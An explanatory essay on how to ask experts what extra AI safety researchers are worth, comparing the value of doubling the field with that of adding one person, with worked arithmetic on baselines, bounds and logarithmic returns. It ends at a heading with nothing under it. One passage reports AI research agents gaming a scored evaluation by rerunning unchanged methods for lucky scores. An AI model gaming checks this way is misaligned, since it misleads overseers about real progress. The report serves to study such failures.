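# Asking experts what more AI safety researchers are worth: doubling the field versus adding one person

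## The two questions and why their answers are compared

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to steer their own future. An irreversible AI takeover would count even if everyone survived it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, discusses this case in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. AI safety researchers try to lower this risk, but there are not many of them. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 and guesses that the true figure is a few thousand.

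How much would more of them help? There are two natural ways to put this to an expert.

- **The doubling question:** How much would the risk fall if total AI safety effort were twice what it will otherwise be?
- **The one-researcher question:** How much would the risk fall if one more researcher joined the field?

Someone choosing a career needs an answer to the one-researcher question, since they can add only themselves to the field. A funder choosing grants needs to value an increase somewhere between one researcher and a doubling. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute awarded the first grants from its Alignment Project, a fund of some £27 million, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A programme of that size pays for far more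 than one researcher but far fewer than would double the field. To estimate its value, the funder has to scale up the answer for one researcher or scale down the answer for doubling.

People compare the answers because both questions are about the same curve, which relates total effort to risk. The answer to one question therefore limits the reasonable answers to the other.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no data showing how the risk changes with research budgets. Researchers fall back on expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for their estimates. For example, the organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median of the 59 answers reported in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 25%.

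Some of the people who supply such numbers dislike doing so. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, came to regret taking part in a large survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The objection applies more strongly to the two questions here, because an expert has to imagine both the catastrophe and what the extra researchers would have done about it.

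### Absolute and relative, average and marginal

Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 18%. The absolute reduction is 2 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 10%. If the risk started at 5%, the same relative reduction would lower it by only half a percentage point.

This distinction matters for AI risk because experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely. In 2021, the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers for their probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and 80,000 Hours reports that their answers ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. Even if the most optimistic reviewer thought that doubling the field would halve the risk, the reduction would be far less than 2 percentage points.

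Percentage points are clumsy for measuring one person's contribution, so some writers use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. The most optimistic reviewer's estimate of the entire risk is a fifth of a microdoom.

The other distinction is between average and marginal value. If 1,000 researchers have together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, their average value is 100 microdooms each. The marginal value is what the next person would add, which is usually less because the people already there have taken the most promising work.

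It is easy to mistake the average value of a researcher for the value of adding one. In *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a prospective safety researcher assumed a 10% chance that the research community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average. The commenter argued that the chance of success with 500 people is a lot more than half the chance with 1,000, so the second 500 must add less than the first 500. The researcher accepted the point and added a correction based on how much it would matter if the field were half as large.

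### The 80,000 Hours formula

The doubling question has a settled place in a formula for comparing social problems. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for promising causes to fund, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. (The letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness.) 80,000 Hours adopted the quantitative form and sets it out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors:

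- Scale = benefit ÷ percentage of the problem removed
- Solvability = percentage of the problem removed ÷ percentage growth in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in effort ÷ one more person

Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentage of the problem removed and the percentage growth in effort, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the benefit from one more person, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know.

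Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the field has 1,000 people. Solving 1% of the problem would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk, which is the scale. If an expert thinks that doubling the field, a 100% increase, would solve 10% of the problem, then solvability is 0.1% of the problem for each 1% of extra effort. Adding one person increases the field by 0.1%, which is the neglectedness. Multiplying the three gives the risk that one more person would remove, 0.002 percentage points, or 20 microdooms.

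Neglectedness can mostly be scored by counting, but 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest factor to score. When solving a problem requires new techniques, as AI safety does, the solvability score usually rests on judgement calls, "ideally based on a survey of expert opinion". Using the formula therefore requires someone to ask experts the doubling question.

Until early 2017, 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively. That February, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve. It suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage a problem does by 10–100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% where progress is slow. For a 20% risk and a field of 1,000 people, the value of one more person therefore ranges from 2 to 200 microdooms, depending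 only on the solvability estimate. The change made the mathematics clean, as 80,000 Hours said at the time, but the scores were as hard to assign as before. The doubling question is still in the organisation's current career guide, where *How to choose which world problem to focus on* invites readers to make a rough guess at the answer for any two problems they are considering.

Solvability is a share of the remaining problem, while the doubling question, as worded above, asks for a fall in the risk itself. An expert who answers "10%" may mean a tenth of the risk or ten percentage points. At a 20% risk, the second reduction is five times the first.

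*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by the forum writer Arepo, raises a deeper objection to the formula. It argues that the middle terms are irrelevant because they cancel, so any quantity could take their place in the numerator and denominator without changing the product. The algebra is right. After seeing a draft, 80,000 Hours replied that solvability is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that goes with a percentage change in another. That answers part of the objection, since an elasticity is a real quantity that an expert could have views about.

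But elasticities describe small changes, and a doubling is not small. The expert's figure is for a 100% increase in effort, while the newcomer adds 0.1%. The units cancel either way, but the figure only applies to the newcomer if each percentage point of effort produces the same amount of progress at both sizes, which is an empirical question.

The scoring tables that accompany 80,000 Hours' formula implicitly count each extra person as an equal share of a doubling of the field. A field with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness. A problem scores 6 for solvability if a doubling would solve 10% of it, and 16 for scale if solving it would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points. 80,000 Hours translates the total of 28 into a reduction in existential risk of 0.001% per extra person, or 10 microdooms. This equals a tenth of 10 percentage points divided by 1,000, so each newcomer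 counts for exactly a thousandth of a doubling. Yet 80,000 Hours also says in the same article that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that every doubling of effort brings the same absolute benefit. In that case, the next person to join is worth more than a thousandth of the doubling, because later arrivals are worth less. The difference is modest, and 80,000 Hours calls these figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores for comparing problems.

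### A mismatch

The gaps can be far larger when an expert answers both questions directly. Suppose an expert is told that the field has 1,000 researchers. The expert estimates that doubling the field would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and that adding one researcher would cut it by one in a million.

Both answers sound plausible. An effect of 2 points seems a modest estimate for doubling a whole field, and one in a million seems suitably small for adding one person to a field of a thousand.

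The two answers conflict when converted to the same unit, though. Two percentage points is 20,000 microdooms, or an average of 20 for each of 1,000 new people. The next person to join should do better than that average, at about 29 microdooms if returns are logarithmic. So the expert has valued the same person at both 29 microdooms and 1.

| What the expert was asked | Answer given | Implied value of the next researcher, under logarithmic returns |
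|---|---|---|
| Double the field of 1,000 | 2 percentage points | about 29 microdooms |
| Add one researcher | 1 in a million | 1 microdoom |

The expert's two answers conflict under any curve without increasing returns, not just a logarithmic one. If the next researcher is worth 1 microdoom, and each one after that is worth no more than the one before, then a thousand of them are worth at most 1,000 microdooms, or 0.1 percentage points. The expert's answer for doubling the field was 2 percentage points. To hold both answers, the expert would have to believe that later recruits achieve more than the next one would, perhaps because a large field can take on projects that a small one cannot. That view is coherent, but the expert may instead have pictured different things in the two cases, such as a typical new graduate for the one-researcher question and a well-led expansion for the doubling.

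Funding decisions depend on which answer is right. Suppose a funder could add 100 people to the field. Scaling up the one-researcher answer gives a benefit of no more than 100 microdooms (again assuming that returns do not increase), while scaling down the same expert's doubling answer along a logarithmic curve gives about 2,750. A grant programme that looks like a poor use of money on the first estimate could look excellent on the second.

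### Do experts really answer this way?

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which the same experts answered both questions, so the evidence that their answers conflict is indirect.

Most surveys cover only the level of risk or what people believe about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find patterns in their beliefs, but did not ask what added effort would achieve. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. That question is closer to asking what added effort would achieve, but it yields a ranking without estimates of how much each activity would reduce the risk.

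The organisers of the 2026 summit came closer still when they asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", so their answers again give a direction but no magnitude. Even the direction is hard to interpret. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* suspected that some attendees had imagined the whole field growing while others had imagined dividing a fixed pool of resources. If people at a specialist summit can interpret "the margin" in two ways, a question about one more researcher is likely to be ambiguous too.

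Surveys of AI researchers at large provide better evidence that wording matters. The research group AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents to its 2023 survey, according to its *FAQ*. It varies the framing of some questions between respondents, and each person sees only one version. Comparing the groups can show that phrasing changes the typical answer, but not that any one person holds two incompatible views, which is what the mismatch above would require.

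Not every apparent contradiction is real. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, introduces them under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". One reader checked the full text of two questions whose answers seemed to clash and found that one asked about the next 100 years while the other set no time limit, which explained some of the difference.

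## Wording the questions: what each must specify

Like a missing time limit, an unstated baseline can make two answers look inconsistent. The baseline (N) is the existing amount of effort that both questions describe adding to. It can be measured in people or in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working full time for a year. Experts who picture different baselines will tend to give different answers even if they agree about everything else, and a single expert who switches baseline between the questions will tend to give answers that look inconsistent.

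### Who counts as a safety researcher

Any count of the field needs rules about whom to include. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, counted about 400 full-time equivalents. This left out people who were still training, engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose, and people working on neighbouring problems such as great-power conflict. It also left out about 800 people in complementary roles, who would have roughly tripled the count.

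Even with the rules fixed, estimates could still differ widely. Hilton estimated the number of technical researchers in three ways and got means of 196, 267 and 580. The 90% interval for the largest estimate ran from 125 to 1,848.

The field has grown since. The 2025 count of 1,100 consists of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, and nobody seems to have published a reliable total for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, lists such a total among the figures its author most wants.

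The 2025 count mostly covers people at organisations known for safety work, and it may be far too low for the big AI companies. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough tally of safety staff at the leading companies. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports the tally as about 373 people at four companies, some 200 of them at OpenAI. The 2025 count has about 105 people at the same four companies, including 25 at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. Replacing the 105 with 373 would raise the count's total by about a quarter. Mentat also points out that the tally does not define "working on safety".

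Counting trainees could change the total further. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 count for the whole field. Counting each of them as a researcher would roughly triple the total, while counting full-time equivalents would add only 500 to 625, assuming a fellowship lasts three months.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI and argued that some of their work helps with safety whether or not they intend it to. The essay counted this adjacent work as 80% less effective than dedicated work. If 5% of the work of 90,000 academics is relevant, it is equivalent, after that discount, to 900 more dedicated researchers. One commenter thought the discount should be much steeper, because alignment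 (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) probably needs focused attention from people trying to solve it.

How the field is defined affects any per-person estimate. A fall in risk of 2 percentage points is 50 microdooms per person if it comes from 400 new people, 18 if it comes from 1,100, and fewer than 7 if it comes from 3,000. An expert who defines the field broadly should expect a doubling to reduce risk more, since it adds more people, but there's no reason to expect the larger reduction to exactly offset the larger number of people. The question should therefore state both the number of researchers and the rule for who counts as one.

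### Today's headcount or total effort

Research accumulates, so the reduction in risk presumably depends on the total work done by the time it matters, rather than on the number of people working today. If the field has already done 5,000 researcher-years of work and adds 1,000 a year for ten years, the total will be 15,000.

If the headcount doubles now and stays doubled, the next ten years will supply 20,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000. The 5,000 researcher-years already worked stay the same, so the total rises from 15,000 to 25,000, an increase of 67%. Doubling the total would take two and a half times the planned headcount for the whole ten years.

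| Change | Extra researcher-years | Rise in total effort |
|---|---|---|
| One more researcher for one year | 1 | 0.007% |
| One more researcher for ten years | 10 | 0.07% |
| Headcount doubles for one year | 1,000 | 7% |
| Headcount doubles for ten years | 10,000 | 67% |
| Headcount is 2.5 times as large for ten years | 15,000 | 100% |

One researcher-year is 1/15,000 of the total effort, but it's easy to mistake it for 1/1,000 because the field has 1,000 people. If doubling the total effort would cut the risk by 3 percentage points, dividing that reduction evenly among the researcher-years gives 2 microdooms for each. Dividing it by the headcount instead gives 30, which is 15 times too high.

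The baseline also depends on how much the field will grow without any help. The 2025 count found that the number of technical researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, the field in the example would supply about 27,000 researcher-years over the decade, and one researcher-year would be about 1/32,000 of the total. The headcount would also double in under four years. An expert who takes "doubling the field" to mean reaching twice today's size would then be describing growth that would happen anyway, so the doubling question compares effort with what it would otherwise be.

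A shorter horizon has the opposite effect. If powerful AI arrives in three years, a field of constant size will have put in 8,000 researcher-years by then. Each researcher-year is a larger share of that total, but doubling the headcount adds only 38% to it. So an expert who expects AI sooner should give a higher share for one researcher-year and a lower share for doubling the field, even before considering whether the research would have time to make a difference.

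### The 2015 tool

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project put an interactive tool on its website that used the eventual size of the field as the baseline. The post announcing it, *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, credits the method and most of the reasoning to Cotton-Barratt, who had quantified the ITN framework. A collaborator posted it and helped with the code. Users entered three estimates:

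1. the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI systems, given all the safety work that people will do;
2. the size of the safety research community by the time those systems arrive;
3. the percentage of the bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert.

The output was the probability that joining the community would avert an existential catastrophe. If the risk is 10% and a doubling would avert a tenth of the bad scenarios, the doubling reduces the risk by 1 percentage point. Spread evenly over an eventual community of 5,000, that is 2 microdooms (two in a million) per person, before any adjustment for diminishing returns. Mistakenly entering today's headcount of 1,000 would give 10 microdooms.

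The first estimate must also specify how much safety work it assumes. If the risk would be 20% without any safety work and 10% with the work people are going to do, a further doubling can only reduce the remaining 10%, so starting from 20% would double the answer.

The post describes the method as crude and says its answers should be right to "within a few orders of magnitude". Even with an error of only two orders of magnitude either way, an estimate of 2 microdooms could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200.

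One commenter wrote that they had been confused about the value of joining the field and, with the tool, were now confused about the total risk and the effect of doubling the field instead. The reply was that both inputs were still hard to estimate, but that it was substantially easier to have an intuition about their plausible range. The commenter agreed that the framework meaningfully reduced the problem, but still found the estimates hard to make.

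The reply seems right that people can estimate the share of bad scenarios averted more easily than the value of one researcher. The share normally lies between 0 and 100%, and most people can at least say whether 1% or 50% sounds more plausible. One researcher's value could be a hundredth of a microdoom or a hundred microdooms, and few people have any feel for either number. But an easy intuition may still be wrong, and neither side of the exchange had a way to check.

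Another commenter objected to using eventual size as the baseline. They argued that early work is worth more per person, and that adding lots of people at the end can't make up for its absence because some work has to be done in sequence. The reply was a guess that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten, since a field that ends up larger will usually have been larger earlier too. That's reasonable for a doubling, which would normally take years, but less convincing for one researcher, who joins at a particular time.

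The one-researcher question needs a starting date because earlier work may be worth more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people should generally prefer earlier work on existential risks, other things being equal, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. The table above weights a researcher-year in the first year the same as one in the tenth, but on this argument the first should count for more.

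### A year or a career, average or typical

"One more researcher" also leaves open how long the person stays. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives its estimates per additional career, starting from a field of 350 people. A career might last three years or forty, and the answer depends directly on that length.

A question about adding one person must also specify how good that person is. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, built a calculator that accounts for both years worked and quality. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, expected to have about 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) arrived. The calculator counts a new graduate as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years, 0.7 for the next two and 0.8 after that. The 3.6 years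 therefore come to about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of a field total of roughly 15,000 researcher-years. With the same weights, ten years come to 6.8.

The 0.3 comes from a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. Hazem assumes that newcomers to AI safety resemble this half. After a reader found that the post had attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose published estimate was 25%, Hazem warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too. Correcting that figure doesn't change the structure of the calculation.

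Researchers' output is so uneven that the mean is well above what a typical researcher produces. In one of the models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, the mean, 286 microdooms, lies above the 90th percentile. An expert who pictures a typical value from that distribution will give a much smaller number than one who works out the mean, even though they hold the same beliefs. The mean is the right figure to compare with a doubling, because a thousand new people would include some of the rare, very productive ones. It's also the right figure for someone who has no idea where in the distribution they will fall, though most people have some idea.

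The doubling question has to specify the quality of the recruits too. If 1,000 recruits with 30% of the average researcher's output join a field of 1,000, the headcount doubles but research effort goes up by only 30%.

### Whether mentors, compute and management grow too

New researchers need supervision. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could mentor others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire only people who need very little supervision, even when they have money to hire more.

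The shortages extend beyond mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers and senior operations staff are particularly hard to find, and that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. The review relies heavily on material from MATS and from grantmakers, so these findings are less independent than they look. MATS Research describes its results as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. Still, hiring 1,000 graduates and no mentors would not double the field's capacity.

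"Doubling the field" can mean doubling only the number of researchers, or also doubling the mentors, managers, computing power and grantmakers. The first will usually be worth much less. The pace also matters, because a junior researcher hired this year might be able to mentor others in five years but can't next month.

The value of adding one researcher depends on seniority. A new junior who takes a mentor's last free place may keep out another junior, so the field gains only the difference between their contributions. A senior researcher who can supervise four people may let the field hire four who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and a good head of operations can have a similar effect without doing any research.

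### How other people respond

The doubling question describes an outcome in which total effort is twice what it would otherwise have been, however that came about, so any displacement is already accounted for. The same is true of the one-researcher question if it means that the field ends up with one more person than it would otherwise have had.

An expert asked about adding one researcher to the field can easily think the question is about accepting a job, which someone else might otherwise have filled. To account for this replacement, Hazem counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional, and describes the figure as a judgement call. With that figure, if adding one researcher to the field is worth 10 microdooms, accepting a job is worth 3.

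There is little evidence on displacement. Hazem cites figures that put growth in applications to the MATS programme at 80% a year and growth in the number of working researchers at only 25%, and takes this as a reason to doubt that an equally good replacement is always available. The figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, since having more applicants for each post makes a replacement easier to find. Asking about a net addition avoids the issue, and someone choosing a career can then discount the answer for displacement themselves.

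The doubling question takes the final number of researchers as given, so a grantmaker who wants to know what the grants will achieve has to estimate separately how other donors will respond. If a government pays for 500 new researchers and private donors move their money elsewhere, the field might grow by only 300.

Both questions should allow a negative answer, because AI developers also respond to safety research and their response could increase the risk. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote there that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive at all. In reply to Dickens, Hazem suggested an example in which doubling the staff has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by a tenth and a 10%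 chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected reduction is 8% of the risk, but an expert who leaves out the bad case would report 10%.

### Which catastrophe, and by what date

Some questions cover only human extinction, while others also include any permanent loss of control over the future. Extinction can be a small part of that broader risk. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that earlier respondents had estimated only the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and wondered whether they thought this made up less than a quarter of total existential risk from AI.

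Suppose an expert puts the total existential risk from AI at 8% and the risk of extinction by 2100 at 2%, and thinks that doubling the field would remove a tenth of either. Doubling would then lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points under the broad definition and 0.2 under the narrow one. If the doubling question used one definition and the one-researcher question used the other, the expert's two answers would be inconsistent by a factor of four, even with no error of judgement.

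A deadline changes what counts as success. If extra research delays a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105, the delay counts as prevention under a question about the risk before 2100, but not under a question with no deadline. A deadline also limits how much new researchers can contribute, since someone who joins now can do little about a catastrophe in 2028 but may have decades to help prevent one in 2090.

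### When AI agents do the research

The further away the date in the question, the less safe it is to assume that people will do most of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and started again, for up to 48 hours.

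For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of the same problems. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Existing tests can also measure the faults in the study, and success on them may not carry over to research that lacks a good test. The team caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, so somebody has to monitor the agents.

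How many researchers such an agent is worth depends on the measure and the task. An hour of a person's time costs about as much as 37 hours of an agent's. An agent may be worth more than a person for proposing and testing fixes to a measurable fault. The experiment doesn't show what an agent is worth for deciding which faults to measure, because people had already chosen the tests. Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from and found that they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So a new researcher may add very little by contributing ideas of that kind, but could add a lot by building a test for a fault that nobody can yet measure.

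AI agents affect the baseline. Suppose 1,000 people work alongside agents that do as much as another 3,000. If the number of people doubles and the supply of agents stays fixed, total effort rises from 4,000 to 5,000, or 25%. If each newcomer brings three researchers' worth of agents, total effort doubles. One new researcher adds one unit of effort in the first case and four in the second. A funder could also double total effort without hiring anyone by paying for more agents, but only for work that agents can do.

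AI may also widen the gap between senior and junior researchers. The people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. An expert who pictures today's new graduate may therefore be valuing a job that will barely exist for much of the period the question covers.

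### A matched pair of questions

Using the numbers from the worked example, both questions could begin with the same assumptions. People have already put 5,000 researcher-years into reducing existential risk from AI and will put in 1,000 a year for the next ten years, a total of 15,000. A researcher-year means one person of average productivity working full time for a year, with the AI tools that researchers will normally have. The questions could then read:

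- **Doubling:** Suppose the total were 30,000 researcher-years, with mentors, managers, computing power and AI agents growing in proportion. By how many percentage points would this change the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?
- **One researcher:** Suppose the field had one more researcher of average productivity for all ten years than it would otherwise have had, with the same support as everyone else, making the total 15,010. By how many microdooms would this change the same probability?

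On these definitions, doubling the field adds 1,500 of the researchers described in the second question. This makes the two answers easy to compare, but it is unrealistic, because no funder could find that many mentors in time and few newcomers are as productive as the average researcher from their first day. Someone who wants to value a real hiring programme should also ask about that programme, with the mentors it would actually have.

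## Converting one answer into the other

Once both questions describe the same field, simple arithmetic links the answers. Take the field of 1,000 researchers from the earlier mismatch, where doubling would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, and imagine the second thousand arriving one at a time. The first arrival takes the field from 1,000 to 1,001, and the last takes it from 1,999 to 2,000. If R(n) is the risk with n researchers, their contributions add up like this:

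[R(N) − R(N+1)] + [R(N+1) − R(N+2)] + … + [R(2N−1) − R(2N)] = R(N) − R(2N) = D

Each term between R(N) and R(2N) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The effects of the N additions therefore sum to the doubling effect D, and their average is D/N, which here is 20 microdooms.

This needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. Some of the newcomers could even do harm, as long as others made up for it. But it does rule out the plausible-sounding answer that doubling the field would help even though no single researcher would make any difference, because a thousand contributions of zero add up to zero. An expert can say that the *next* researcher would add nothing, but then some later researcher must be worth more than 20 microdooms.

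Even an expert who firmly believes that research works by thresholds should give the next researcher a positive value rather than zero, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt starts from a threshold model in the first of a series of posts on problems of unknown difficulty. In this model, effort achieves nothing until it reaches some critical level, at which point it solves the whole problem. If everyone knew that the critical level was 1,600 researchers, the 600th newcomer would be worth the full 2 points and the other 999 would be worth nothing. If the level is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 1,001 to 2,000, each newcomer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the person who gets the field there, and so is worth a thousandth of 2 points, or 20 microdooms.

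80,000 Hours treats chances the same way when it scores solvability. A 10% chance of solving an entire problem gets the same score as a guaranteed 10% reduction in the problem.

### Bounds from a doubling and a halving

We can infer little from the average about the next researcher's value without an assumption about how contributions vary. The weakest useful assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that each added researcher contributes no more than the one before. The next researcher then contributes at least as much as any other in the coming thousand, so the marginal value m is at least the average, D/N.

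The doubling effect gives no useful upper limit on the value of adding one person, because returns could diminish so steeply that the next person supplies the whole 2 points and everyone after that supplies nothing. To rule this out, an expert also has to say what the existing researchers are worth, and the convenient way to ask is to have the expert imagine the field at half its size. The halving effect (H) is the rise in risk when the field shrinks from N researchers to N/2.

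The N/2 researchers whom the halving removes contribute H between them, or 2H/N each on average. Under diminishing returns, the last of them to join contributes no more than that average, and the next newcomer contributes no more than the last. Together the two answers give

D/N ≤ m ≤ 2H/N

Suppose the expert thinks that halving the field of 1,000 would raise the risk by 2.5 points. The next researcher is then worth between 20 and 50 microdooms. An answer of 1 microdoom is far below that range, so the expert has to give up that answer, the answer about halving the field, the answer about doubling it, or the belief that returns diminish.

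The bounds also provide a check on whether D and H are consistent. If D is more than twice H, the lower bound is above the upper bound, so no curve with diminishing returns fits both answers.

The prospective safety researcher who had divided the field's whole effect by its headcount corrected the mistake by asking how much a field half the size would have achieved. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, another version of the same post, makes this correction. It assumes that each researcher adds a fixed percentage less than the one before, and uses the answer to the halving question to set that percentage. Suppose 1,000 people have cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points, and 500 would have cut it by 5. The average researcher is worth 75 microdooms, but under this assumption the next one is worth about 35, and doubling the field would cut the risk by another 1.9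 points.

### The logarithmic conversion

The usual way to get a single number is to assume logarithmic returns. Going from N researchers to n takes log2(n/N) doublings, each worth D, so the risk falls by D × log2(n/N). For one more researcher, n is N + 1:

m = D × log2(1 + 1/N)

With D at 2 points and N at 1,000, m is 28.8 microdooms.

Adding one person to a field of a thousand provides more than a thousandth of the benefit of doubling it, because growth compounds. If the field grows by 0.1% at a time, each step adds slightly more people than the last, and about 693 steps double it. Each step provides the same benefit, so the first step, which is one person, provides 1/693 of the total. Later steps need more people, nearly two each by the end, so each person adds less. The first newcomer is therefore worth 28.8 microdooms and the thousandth 14.4, and the average over all of them is 20.

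For any large field the formula simplifies to

m ≈ 1.44 × D/N

where 1.44 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. At N = 1,000 the approximation is off by less than 0.1%. It fails for tiny fields. If the field has one member, the second person *is* the doubling and must be worth exactly D, which the full formula gives and the shortcut does not.

On the same curve, k newcomers are worth D × log2(1 + k/N), which gives the earlier figure of 2,750 microdooms for 100 people joining the field of 1,000. Multiplying the 28.8 for one person by 100 would give 2,880, which is slightly too high because the hundredth recruit joins a bigger field than the first.

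Cotton-Barratt reaches this curve from ignorance. When nobody knows even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, each doubling of effort should have a roughly equal chance of solving it. The model spreads the possible difficulties evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible level x and a highest plausible level y. The chance of having solved the problem by the time effort reaches z is then

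log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

The slope of this curve at z, which is the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem, is 1/(z × w), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x. A wider range reduces the chance of success from one more unit and from a doubling by the same proportion, so the 1.44 stays the same. It also stays the same if the work so far has failed, because failure raises the lower end of the range to z, which increases both chances by the same proportion.

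Another way to ask is how likely success is by the time total effort reaches some large multiple of its present level. The answer can be converted using a later post in the series, in which Cotton-Barratt estimates the benefit of extra work. The benefit of one more unit is k × B/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the effort so far and k measures tractability. k is the chance of success divided by the natural logarithm of the multiple. In one of the post's examples, the chance of success is two-thirds by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold, which makes k about 0.145. With a 20% risk and a baseline of 1,000 researchers, that gives 29 microdooms for the next researcher and 2 percentage points for a doubling, almost exactly the figures in the running example.

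Some experts may find it easier to estimate the chance that a hundredfold effort would solve the problem than to say what a doubling would do. The exact multiple matters little because k depends on its logarithm. If a two-thirds chance of success takes a thousandfold effort rather than a hundredfold one, k falls by only a third.

### Working backwards from one researcher

Turning the formula round gives the doubling effect that an answer about one researcher implies:

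D = m ÷ log2(1 + 1/N) ≈ 0.69 × N × m

One expert valued the next researcher at 1 microdoom, which implies that doubling the field is worth about 693 microdooms, or 0.07 percentage points. When asked about the doubling directly, the same expert answered 2 percentage points, 29 times as much.

Further along the curve, the expert's smaller figure of 1 microdoom implies that ten doublings, which multiply the field by 1,024, would lower a 20% risk by only 0.7 points, to 19.3%. The expert may not believe that a million researchers would achieve so little. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a reason for doubt. If one doubling has a 10% chance of solving a baseline problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need a thousand times the resources for the same chance. The paper argues that most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable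 than that. By comparison, the expert's figure implies that a thousandfold effort would remove only 3.5% of the risk.

That is a rule of thumb, and the post allows exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for solving. A commenter on the post says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI risk, saw no promising approach to the core problem at the time. Someone who shares that view can reasonably stand by 1 microdoom, but they should then lower the 2 points.

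### Linear returns

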